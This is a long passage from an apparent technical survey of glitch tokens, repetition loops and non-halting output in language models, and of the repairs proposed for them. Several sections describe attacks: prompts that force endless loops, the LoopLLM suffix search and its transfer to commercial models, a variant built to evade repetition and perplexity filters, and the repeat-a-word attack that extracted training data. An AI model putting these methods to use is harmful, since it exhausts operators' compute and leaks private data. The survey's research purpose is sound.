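Entropy is zero when the model is certain and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Computing it for every entry would be slow, so GlitchMiner uses the gradient, which indicates how H changes as the input vector changes. From a current token c with input vector e(c) and gradient g, it estimates the entropy of another token as:

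H(t) ≈ H(c) + g · (e(t) − e(c))

The estimate is reliable only at short distances, so the search considers just the 32 nearest neighbors of c. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and starts again. A candidate counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

Across ten models, GlitchMiner's first 2,000 candidates contained 980 glitch tokens on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking, which uses simple vector statistics, and 83 for GlitchHunter. GlitchMiner's advantage over the vector statistics is modest on average but varies by model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, GlitchMiner found 532 glitch tokens and the vector statistics found 186. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector statistics were ahead after 1,000 candidates, by 664 to 568.

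### Why the counts differ so much

There is no agreed number of glitch tokens even for a single model. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 vocabulary entries, and four studies arrived at very different totals for it:

- Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in the base model, testing only the 639 most suspicious entries.
- Wu and colleagues found 532 in the chat version among 2,000 candidates, with three repetition prompts that all had to fail.
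- Li and colleagues found about 2,300 in the chat version with the repeat, spell and count tests.
- Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, found 4,743 in the chat version with a single repetition prompt and nearly the whole vocabulary.

The highest count is more than 200 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from how many entries each study tested, but much of it comes from how each study defined a failure. A model can miscount the letters in a token, or leave out a space when repeating it, even when the token's vector is not badly trained.

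Some entries on the longer lists are common. For example, Li and colleagues count "doesn", the start of "doesn't", as a glitch token in Vicuna-13B because the model misspelled it. They also report that glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the tokens in three widely used chat and instruction datasets, which would be surprising if all of them were rare in training. So the three-part test finds both badly learned tokens and ordinary ones that the model cannot spell.

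Glitch token counts are easier to compare when they come from the same test. Fan and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct with the same single prompt and found 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the drop to larger and broader training data.

The highest rates come from Tang and colleagues, who applied the repeat, spell and count tests to every vocabulary entry in ten recent models. Depending on the model, between 11.86% and 19.50% of entries failed at least one test. Counting only failures to repeat would reduce the total number of glitch tokens across the ten models from 265,098 to 146,079. In each model, 15 to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the character count. The researchers note that at least 80% of each vocabulary passed that test, so the failures are not just a general inability to count. Even so, this group is much broader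 than the 0.1 to 1% of entries with clearly undertrained vectors.

### Tokens that contain part of a character

A token that occurs often in training can still fail when it appears next to certain other tokens. Byte-level tokenizers ignore the boundaries between characters, so they sometimes merge part of one character with its neighbor. For example, the Japanese character ミ consists of the bytes E3 83 9F. One token may end with E3 83 and another may begin with 9F, so the character appears only when the second token directly follows the first. Such incomplete tokens have no meaning by themselves and depend heavily on the tokens next to them.

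*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,224 incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 2,956 in Command-R's. The researchers paired incomplete tokens that complete each other but mix two writing systems, a combination that almost never occurs in real text. To rule out poor training as the cause of any failures, they used only tokens that Land and Bartolo's statistics placed in the better-trained half of each vocabulary. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with about the same amount of training.

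They counted a failure only if the model could not repeat the pair in any of four prompts. They also fed the improbable pairs to the models in a different split, one that kept every character whole:

| Model | Improbable pairs | Pairs of complete tokens | Improbable pairs, characters kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE-3.0-7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
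| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The new split reduced failures in four of the five models, even though it uses more tokens and the tokenizer would never produce it. Because the text stayed the same, the incomplete tokens must be the main cause of the failures in those four models. The exception, Command-R, remains unexplained, though Jang and colleagues suggest that its vocabulary, about twice as large as the others', may have affected how well it learned the tokens.

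Incomplete tokens can also make the output invalid. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokenizer with fewer entries than Unicode has characters either cannot represent some text or allows the model to generate invalid UTF-8. Invalid UTF-8 can break software that expects valid text. Developers can avoid incomplete tokens by forbidding merges across character boundaries, but only before they train the model.

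### Repairing glitch tokens

Deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens may not repair a model already in use. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, the number of glitch tokens went up. The repair might be expected to help because, without the merge rule, the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces, which the model may know better.

For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer also uses it as a step in building "Infrastructure", which the model handles normally. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens instead of producing one, and the model fails the tests on it.

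In Llama, deleting the last merge of every glitch token repaired 36.82% of them but broke 9.73% of the normal tokens. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, about 8,100 tokens were repaired and about 10,300 were broken, which raised the glitch rate from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen, the rate rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. Also deleting earlier merges broke even more normal tokens.

GlitchPatch keeps all the merge rules and replaces known glitch tokens with normal ones only after the tokenizer has finished. The tokenizer can still build "Infrastructure", and GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only when it occurs as a token by itself.

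Most glitch tokens have several possible replacements, and the best one differs from token to token. GlitchPatch therefore searches for it in advance:

1. It lists the ways to spell the string with normal tokens, including tokens that played no part in the original merges.
2. It ranks them by how often their tokens and neighboring pairs fail in a few short tests, and keeps the best eight.
3. It discards any candidate that fails a basic repeat, spell or count test, and scores the rest on 12 further prompts.
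4. It tests the winner on four new prompts and stores the replacement only if the model passes all of them.

The score weighs repairs against new errors and added length:

U = F/12 − 2 × R/P − 0.02 × A/8

F is the number of previously failed prompts that the model now passes, and P is the number it passed before the change. R is the number of previously passed prompts that it now fails, and A is the number of added tokens. GlitchPatch requires a score of at least 0.05 to accept a replacement. If the model passed four prompts with the original token, a replacement that adds two tokens and fixes six failed prompts scores 0.495. If the replacement also makes the model fail one of the four prompts it used to pass, the score falls to −0.005 and GlitchPatch rejects it.

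Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three methods that intervene inside the model. GlitchProber, from 2024, monitors neurons that are almost always active or almost always inactive for normal tokens, and corrects them when a glitch token disturbs them. GlitchEdit blends the glitch token's vector with those of normal neighbors. GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, adds a small set of trained weights that switches on only when the prompt contains a glitch token.

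The ten models cover six tokenizer families. The last four columns give the share of glitch tokens that each method repaired, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | Glitch rate before | Glitch rate after GlitchPatch | GlitchPatch | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchProber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.17 | 2.58 | 85.00 | 68.07 | 59.16 | 21.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.38 | 1.11 | 91.04 | 78.48 | 65.03 | 30.97 |
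| Gemma-4-31B | 13.75 | 1.51 | 89.00 | 81.28 | 66.37 | 36.19 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.42 | 3.59 | 80.50 | 59.12 | 51.77 | 12.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.86 | 1.48 | 87.50 | 74.02 | 60.48 | 27.01 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.50 | 1.81 | 85.52 | 76.06 | 61.67 | 30.09 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.20 | 2.34 | 83.49 | 64.62 | 52.82 | 17.57 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 19.50 | 3.62 | 81.46 | 67.45 | 53.04 | 20.96 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.20 | 2.25 | 82.97 | 77.59 | 62.83 | 35.69 |
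| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.80 | 2.44 | 84.53 | 60.59 | 50.77 | 14.22 |
| Mean | 14.88 | 2.27 | 85.10 | 70.73 | 58.39 | 24.63 |

GlitchPatch never replaces normal tokens, so it broke none of them. Building the replacement table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 GPUs, and using it added less than 0.1% to the average response time.

Much of the result depends on the choice of replacement. When the researchers always split a glitch token into the two pieces from its last merge and left other tokens unchanged, they repaired only 38 to 44% of glitch tokens in the three models where they tried this.

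The patch also helped on more practical tasks. Tang and colleagues tested five models on answering questions about named things, copying sentences and completing code, all with glitch tokens in the input. The patch raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, so at least the failures it fixed came from the tokens rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens have no usable replacement, mostly because they are already single bytes or very short. Operators must also rebuild the table whenever the model's weights change, for example after fine-tuning. The patch changes only the model's input, so it does not directly address glitch tokens that the model generates.

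The methods' reported success rates vary between studies. Fan and colleagues reported that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens and GlitchProber 50.08%, both well above the figures in the table. They used older models, ran only the repetition test for this comparison, and trained GlitchCleaner on the same kind of prompt they tested it with. Speed results also differ between studies: Fan and colleagues measured 66 tokens per second for the unmodified Llama-2-7b-chat, 63 with GlitchCleaner and 12 with a simple version of GlitchProber, while Tang and colleagues found that GlitchProber added 9.2% to the response time.

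Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), who also developed GlitchPatch, had introduced GlitchEdit because they found, in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, that glitch tokens can also get unsafe answers past a model's safety mechanisms.

### Glitch tokens and output length

A high glitch rate does not mean that a model writes long outputs. Tang and colleagues cut off every test answer after 64 tokens, so a short wrong answer and one that would have continued for 10,000 tokens received the same result. GlitchMiner checks only the next token after the prepared start of the answer, so it doesn't measure length either.

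Li and colleagues measured answer length with no limit on the output. Answers averaged 198.56 tokens for glitch tokens, about 3.3 times the 59.34 for normal ones. This is direct evidence of a link between glitch tokens and longer answers, but the paper doesn't break the result down by model or task. The average would be about the same if every answer became roughly three times as long, which would not involve stalls, or if stalls made 3.4% of the answers run to 4,096 tokens while the rest stayed as short as before.

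The types of errors partly support the first explanation. Li and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into five classes: spelling mistakes, refusals, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question, and random characters. When a model failed to repeat a token, random characters were the most common result, at 30 to 80% of failures depending on the model. Another 16 to 28% were repetitions of the question or requests for clarification. These answers are longer than a repeated word, but they can end normally. None of the five classes covers answers that fail to stop.

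A plausible explanation for real stalls is that the end token normally becomes likely once the model has written the requested string. If the model cannot write the string, it may never reach that point, and the probability of stopping stays low. GlitchPatch would allow a clean test of this because it changes the tokens without changing the text. Without a cap on output, any difference in length with and without the patch would come from the glitch token.

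Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o could not handle many glitch tokens, and that the output sometimes degraded into repetition. They do not report how often this happened or how long the outputs were.

When the prompt is only " Leilan", a video game character's name with a space in front, the smallest GPT-2 model writes long lists of names from games, mythology and religion. Many successive names begin with the same word, such as "Blazing" or "Super". Three other tokens have the same effect, which also appeared consistently in 200 trials on a modified GPT-2 XL.

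The names keep changing, so this is not strictly a loop. GPT-2 probably continues with a list of game data because it saw the token almost only in such lists, which have no natural end. But the case is better evidence that the token affects what GPT-2 writes than that it affects how much, because the experiment by Welleck and colleagues showed that GPT-2 often fails to stop after ordinary text too, at least under greedy decoding.

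A badly learned token can also shorten the output. Land and Bartolo found one entry in GPT-4o's vocabulary that appears to make the model produce an end-of-text token. They also found that StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks an entry for one of the bytes used in UTF-8 and replaces that byte with the end-of-text token.

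## Repeated tokens and output that cycles without end

A model can also get stuck in a loop, repeating the same or nearly the same sequence, on tokens it has learned well. Loops often consist of ordinary words. Each repeat makes the next one more likely, which leaves less probability for the end token.

### How repetition feeds itself

Transformers contain attention heads, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Some of them, called induction heads, specialize in copying. When token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises B's score as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by this behavior.

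This copying is useful for names, quotations and code, but it also applies to the model's own output. Once a model has written A B C A, induction heads make B more likely, then C, then A again. Each repetition adds another match to copy from.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish induction heads that copy single tokens from those that copy whole words by meaning. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Nonsense sequences have no meaning to paraphrase, so copying them depends on the token-level heads.

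Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how strongly repetition reinforces itself. They trained a 750-million-parameter Transformer on Wikipedia text, fed it sequences that each repeated 100 times, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. The sequences were 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first copy. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then leveled off. For sentences that were more probable to begin with, the probabilities rose faster and leveled off higher, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences.

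The experiment did not track the end token, but the effect on it follows from the fact that all probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the end token always gets 2% of whatever the repeated token leaves over:

| Probability of the repeated token | Stopping probability h | Mean further length at that h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 100 tokens |
| 99% | 0.02% | 5,000 tokens |
| 99.99% | 0.0002% | 500,000 tokens |

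Random sampling often breaks the pattern before it becomes this strong. Under greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the same model's output were duplicates, compared with 1.6% under top-k sampling and 1.1% in human text.

Training can also weaken the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences with this loss for each token:

loss = −log(1 − |p(n) − λ × p(n−1)|)

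Here p(n) is the token's probability in the nth copy. With λ = 0.5, the loss is smallest when each copy is half as probable as the one before. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the model became slightly better at predicting normal text. Duplicate four-word sequences fell only to 22%, so many shorter repetitions remained.

### Earlier and later explanations

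An earlier theory attributed repetition to language itself. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, simplified a language model to a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the word before it. Let B be the table of probabilities that one word follows another, leaving out the end token. The end token is an absorbing state, which means that the text cannot continue once it gets there. If m is the average number of words that can follow a given word, their measure of repetition is:

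R = tr(B²)/m + tr(B⁴)/m² + tr(B⁶)/m³ + …

The trace, tr, adds up the chances of returning to the same word after the given number of steps. In a language of two words where each is always followed by the other and the text never ends, every trace is 2 and m is 1, so R is 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which is infinite. If the text has a 10% chance of ending after each word, R falls to about 8.5. Greedy decoding allows only one successor for each word, so m is also 1, which is why the theory predicts severe repetition with greedy decoding.

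Fu and colleagues attributed much of the repetition to "high-inflow" words, which are likely to follow many other words. Their remedy is to change the tokenizer so that it merges pairs such as "involved in" into one token, which leaves fewer separate tokens leading to the same word. In a language model trained on Wikipedia text, repeated snippets made up 91.7% of the output under greedy decoding, 32 to 37% under nucleus sampling, and 28.6% with the merged vocabulary and temperature sampling. Raising the end token's score reduced the figure only to 82.9%.

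A Markov chain has no memory of earlier rounds, so it cannot represent the rising probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured. The role of high-inflow words is also doubtful. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had models generate text greedily from random pairs of tokens, with only the last two tokens as context. In 12 of 13 models, the most common endpoint had higher inflow than at least 90% of tokens. But high-inflow tokens are also frequent, and compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the endpoint had above-average inflow in only one model.

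The same experiment suggests that training data alone does not determine whether a model loops. Pythia and GPT-Neo, two model families trained on the same dataset, often reached the newline token. Pythia models then kept producing newlines, while GPT-Neo models almost always went on to other tokens. These results come from a two-token window without a prompt, and in four of six models the tendency to settle on one token disappeared once the window reached 16 tokens. They are therefore weak evidence of how often the models loop in normal use.

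Researchers have since looked for the parts of the network that sustain a loop. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied neurons linked to repetition. They reduced repetition by disabling components in selected layers, while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduced loops in Gemma 4 models by editing a few components. The components that seemed most important differed between loops, so there is no sign of a single circuit that causes them all.

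### Why a cycle can last forever

Self-reinforcement makes a loop likely to continue, and under greedy decoding the loop can become certain to continue. In *Non-Halting Queries*, Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2025) proved this for models that see only the most recent w tokens, where w is the size of the context window. Suppose the output starts with b other tokens and then repeats a cycle of c tokens. If the cycle is still intact after b + c + w tokens, it never ends.

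A small example shows why. Let the window hold four tokens, and let the output be X followed by the cycle A B C. Here b = 1, c = 3 and w = 4, so the output must stay periodic for eight tokens:

X A B C A B C A

By then the model has already responded to every window that the cycle can produce:

| Last four tokens | Next token |
|---|---|
| A B C A | B |
| B C A B | C |
| C A B C | A |

The last four tokens are now A B C A. Greedy decoding picked B after this window before, and it always picks the same token for the same input, so it picks B again. That produces the second window, which leads to the third, which leads back to the first. The end token can still have some probability at each step, but it is not the most likely token in any of the three windows, so greedy decoding never picks it.

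Greedy decoding with a fixed-length sliding window must eventually stop or cycle, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many windows. A real model has so many possible windows that this argument doesn't guarantee either outcome within a practical output length. Loops matter because they often form after a few tokens.

The theorem assumes that the software drops the oldest token when the window is full and that identical windows give identical results. Many services instead end the output when the context window is full, or much earlier, when the output reaches its cap. On those services, a cycle leads to a stall rather than infinite output.

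With random sampling, the cycle can end. If the end token has the same chance ε in every cycle, the constant-h calculation applies to whole cycles instead of single tokens. For the three-token cycle:

| Chance of the end token per cycle (ε) | Mean length in tokens | Chance of passing 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | about 1 in 19 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 19% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 85% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

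Because the cycle reinforces itself, ε usually falls as it continues. If ε starts at 10% and halves with each round, the cycle has about an 81% chance of lasting ten rounds, by which time ε is about 0.01%. Even if ε fell no further, the output would then run for another 30,000 tokens on average. The first few rounds therefore largely determine whether the output gets stuck in the cycle.

The last row of the table can apply to sampling too. If nucleus sampling uses a threshold of 0.95 and every token in the cycle has a probability above 0.95, the next token in the cycle is the only one left to sample at each step. Sampling then picks the same token as greedy decoding, even at a temperature of 1. Du and colleagues proved that plain sampling always stops eventually, because it never discards the end token.

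### Experiments on base and chat models

Base models fall into cycles easily. Hammouri and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B began an unbroken loop after reading a three-token cycle twice. For some single-token names, three copies were enough to start a loop.

Models trained to follow instructions are harder to trap in a cycle, because the chat template separates the user's text from the answer. Hammouri and colleagues therefore filled a prompt with copies of a cycle and asked for an answer made from the supplied text, so that the model would write the first repeats itself. In an experiment in the later *LoopLLM* paper, repetition in the prompt alone did not make an instruction-tuned model's output more predictable, but a few repeats in its own answer quickly did.

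They tested this on 100 words at temperature 0, with up to 1,000 copies of the word in the prompt:

| Model | Words that caused a loop | Mean number of copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 97% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 93.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 685.2 |

"Non-halting" is too strong a term for the GPT-4o result. OpenAI's interface cut off the answers at 4,096 tokens, while the model's context window held 128,000, so the outputs fell far short of the theorem's condition. The interface gave length as the reason these stalls ended. Still, the recorded probabilities show self-reinforcement in a commercial chat model. In a two-token cycle, the second token was almost certain from the start, and the first soon became so too.

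Higher temperatures made loops harder to start in some models. With one word, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looped at every temperature from 0 to 1, while Claude 3 Opus did not loop above 0.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not loop above 0.2. In one experiment at temperature 1, only about four in ten attempts led to a loop. One loop ran for more than 250,000 tokens, about 31 times the size of the context window. If the end token had kept even a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step, an output that long would occur about once in 72 billion attempts. The end token's chance must have been far smaller, or the sampling method had excluded it.

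These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates do not describe current models. Hammouri and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that newer versions resist the attack better. The attack needed fewer copies to work on GPT-4o than on an older GPT-4, and fewer on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on older Claude models. Small changes in the prompt's wording or spacing could also make the attack fail.

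The researchers used a gradient-based search to look for much shorter prompts, of three tokens, that make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write a chosen token twice. Of the 10,000 prompts the search found, 1,512 caused an endless loop rather than just two repeats.

The team first noticed the problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where software adds passages from a document collection to the prompt. They built 20 such systems from the emails of the energy company Enron and asked each 200 nonsensical questions. About 0.1% of the questions led to loops, always when the retrieved text contained repeated passages such as email headers. The team also instructed the systems to give nonsensical answers made of words from the retrieved text, so the 0.1% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary questions lead to loops.

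### When a model stops repeating

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by abandoning a word it was told to keep repeating. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to repeat a word forever. It often wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text. Some of that text came word for word from its training data, including people's contact details. For $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different memorized passages.

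They measured leaked training data, not output length. After divergence ends one loop, the model may write a short passage and stop, continue for thousands of tokens, or enter another loop.

Only single-token words caused divergence. In a related model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the chance of repeating such a word once more fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats. For words of two or three tokens, the chance stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. Repeating multi-token words leaked nothing in this attack, but it is more likely to fill the output cap.

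The collapse seems to contradict self-reinforcement, in which each repeat should make the next one more likely. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains the collapse through attention sinks. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, and models tend to place surplus weight on the first token of a text, which acts as a sink. To do this, the network must identify the first token.

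In Llama 2, this takes two steps. Heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others before it, so it can attend only to itself, which marks it as the first. One or two neurons in an early layer then respond to this mark by adding very large values to the token's internal state, and these values attract attention in later layers.

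A long run of identical tokens produces the same mark. Suppose k other tokens come before n copies of a word. An attention head adds up the value vectors of all these tokens, each multiplied by its weight, and every copy has the same value vector v in the first layer. If a is the total weight on the earlier tokens, the result is:

output = a × (average of the earlier tokens) + (1 − a) × v

If all tokens receive equal weight, a = k/(k + n). With ten earlier tokens (k = 10), a is 50% after ten copies and about 1% after 1,000. As the copies increase, the output approaches v, which is what the first token of a text would produce by attending only to itself. The network then treats each later copy as if it were at the start of a text, which disrupts its processing.

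The number of repeats needed to create these false sinks varied widely:

| Model | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

Disabling the responsible neurons removed the abnormally large values from both the first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the two share a mechanism. Yona and colleagues also found groups of different tokens that trigger the same heads, so a filter for exact repetition would miss some inputs. But some repeated words never created sinks in Llama 2, and the first-layer behavior was specific to that model. The study also did not establish how false sinks lead to the release of training data.

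The proposed patch holds the sink neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. Across three models, score changes on five benchmarks ranged from −1.83 to +0.97 points, and Mistral's scores dropped slightly on all five.

This study did not measure output length either, but its examples show why the two outcomes should be measured separately. An unpatched Llama 1 stopped repeating "poem", began a passage about 19th-century America, and then kept repeating the same few sentences. In another example, the patched model kept repeating its word as instructed, so repairing divergence can make a repetitive output longer.

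### Optimizing a prompt to start a loop

Hammouri and colleagues wrote their main prompt by hand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *LoopLLM* and measured output length directly. They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied glitch tokens.

LoopLLM adds a 30-token suffix to an ordinary question. The suffix begins as a short cycle repeated several times, and a white-box search then changes it to minimize this loss:

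loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(i)

P(i) is the total probability of all the cycle's tokens at output position i, and N is the output length. The loss is 0.69 if P(i) is 0.5 at every position, and 0.01 if it is 0.99. The formula has no term for the end token, whereas competing attacks are designed to suppress that token directly. The search runs for at most 20 steps. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for each suffix token, tests 128 of them, and keeps the best.

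The researchers tested 12 open instruction-tuned models on 100 ordinary questions, using one version with a one-token cycle and another with a five-token cycle. The baselines were the unmodified question, the question plus a request for a long answer, and two attacks that delay the end token, LLMEffiChecker and Engorgio. These are the mean output lengths in tokens for six of the models:

| Model | Output cap | Normal question | Request for length | LLMEffiChecker | Engorgio | LoopLLM, one token | LoopLLM, five tokens |
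|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 8,192 | 298 | 541 | 1,497 | 461 | 7,439 | 6,398 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 353 | 619 | 1,486 | 396 | 3,892 | 3,398 |
| GLM-4 9B | 4,096 | 188 | 269 | 1,219 | 289 | 3,730 | 3,074 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,048 | 248 | 343 | 845 | 484 | 1,700 | 1,457 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 270 | 412 | 711 | 361 | 836 | 641 |
| StableLM 3B | 1,024 | 222 | 295 | 619 | 353 | 712 | 545 |

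In the paper's summary, LoopLLM reaches more than 90% of the maximum length, compared with 20% for the baselines. LoopLLM's one-token version reached 90% in eight of the 12 models, and between 70 and 83% in the other four. But the 20% figure is accurate for LLMEffiChecker only at the highest cap. At a cap of 1,024 tokens, LLMEffiChecker averaged 60 to 69% of the maximum, and on StableLM it beat LoopLLM's five-token version. Engorgio was also at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for text completion rather than chat. Without a chat template, it averaged 893 of 1,024 tokens on GLM-4, although LoopLLM still reached the full 1,024.

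The success rates also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as a success if at least three runs (more than 12.5%) reached the cap. By this measure, the one-token version succeeded on 46 to 100% of the questions, depending on the model.

On GLM-4, this attack succeeded 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 68% under greedy decoding and 61% at a temperature of 1.2. Greedy decoding makes an established cycle permanent, but it never enters the cycle if another token is even slightly more likely at the start. Sampling at a moderate temperature can start the cycle, and self-reinforcement can then sustain it.

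For black-box attacks on commercial models, the researchers optimized a suffix on open models and sent it to the target unchanged. Combining the gradients of two models with the same tokenizer improved the results. The table gives mean lengths under a cap of 2,048 tokens, with success rates in parentheses:

| Suffix optimized on | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal question) | 341 (0%) | 437 (0%) |
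| Llama 3 8B | 672 (22%) | 648 (10%) |
| Llama 3 3B and 8B | 927 (43%) | 894 (37%) |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 823 (37%) | 847 (32%) |

The best suffixes made answers about 2.7 times as long on DeepSeek-V3 and twice as long on Gemini. These increases are substantial but much smaller than the roughly elevenfold increase on Llama 3 8B in the white-box test, where the output cap was also twice as high.

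The five-token version is weaker but harder to detect. When the researchers stopped any output that repeated one token too many times in a row, the one-token version's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 93% to 14%, while the five-token version's fell only from 79% to 76%. Filters that reject improbable prompts would also miss many of these suffixes, because repetition makes text easy to predict. Prompts with the one-token suffix had an average perplexity of 42, compared with 69 for the ordinary questions.

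## Loops that arise in ordinary use

Loops also occur without an attacker, in answers to simple requests. Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, often loops when writing a long list of facts. Lazaridis and colleagues asked its smallest version, E2B, for the 88 constellations in alphabetical order. In one answer, the first 47 names were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans".

The model listed Virgo as number 47, but it is number 86 in the correct list. The model had skipped about 39 constellations and reached the end of the alphabet with 41 places still to fill.

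### Eight lists and four models

The researchers used eight prompts that asked for lists: the constellations, the episodes of the TV series *Firefly* and *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon, Marvel films, US presidents, EU member states and the noble gases. They ran each prompt with eight random seeds (starting numbers that make sampling repeatable), both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. This gave 128 outputs for each of four models, at a temperature of 0.7, with no repetition penalty and a cap of 1,536 tokens.

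A program then looked for two kinds of loop. In a tight loop, the output ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row. For example, a model may repeat "S1E6: The Detail ... no." until it reaches the cap. In a soft loop, at least four consecutive lines are the same except for their numbering, as in the Volans list.

The table shows how many of the eight outputs in each setting contained a loop:

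| Model | Thinking | Constellations | *Firefly* | *The Wire* | Each of the other five lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | off | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E2B | on | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E4B | off | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| E4B | on | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 26B | off | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 26B | on | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 31B | off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 31B | on | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

All 51 loops came from three of the lists. The models never looped on the presidents or the Pokémon, so length alone doesn't cause looping. Episode titles are harder to recall than presidents, and answers about *Firefly* often got stuck repeating one title, "The Message". The most likely explanation is that loops start when a model lacks the knowledge it needs and continue because each repetition makes another more likely. The study does not show a tokenizer fault, since the repeated names and titles are ordinary text and the researchers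 did not test other ways of splitting them.

The five constellation loops in the 31B model may be false alarms. In longer runs, this model often checked its list letter by letter and wrote "(none)" for W, X, Y and Z. The program counted these lines as a soft loop, even when the model went on to write all 88 names and stopped. People who judged a sample of 81 outputs agreed with 88% of the program's detections, and the program found 82% of the outputs they considered repetitive.

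### Editing a few weights

Lazaridis and colleagues then tried to remove the loops without retraining the models. They worked in four steps:

1. Record an output that loops, and note which token continues the loop.
2. Switch off one part of one layer at a time, and measure how the probability of that token changes.
3. Score every neuron in the most promising layers.
4. Edit the neurons with the strongest scores, generate complete answers, and count the loops.

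The score of a neuron n adds up its estimated influence over all positions p in the text:

score(n) = −Σ a(p) × g(p)

Here a(p) is the neuron's activation, and g(p) is the gradient of the loop token's log-probability with respect to that activation. The score estimates how removing the neuron would change the log-probability, so a negative score means the neuron supports the loop.

For E2B, the second step identified the wrong layers. Inside one constellation loop, the next token had a probability of 0.99997, and switching off part of layer 13 cut this to 0.017. But edits in the layers with the strongest effect did not work well. In layer 15, they only made the model settle on a different constellation. The edit that worked reversed the effect of a single neuron in layer 10, although switching that neuron off changed the token's probability by less than 0.0001. The researchers attribute this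 to the neuron pushing the output slightly toward the loop at every step, an effect that builds up over hundreds of tokens.

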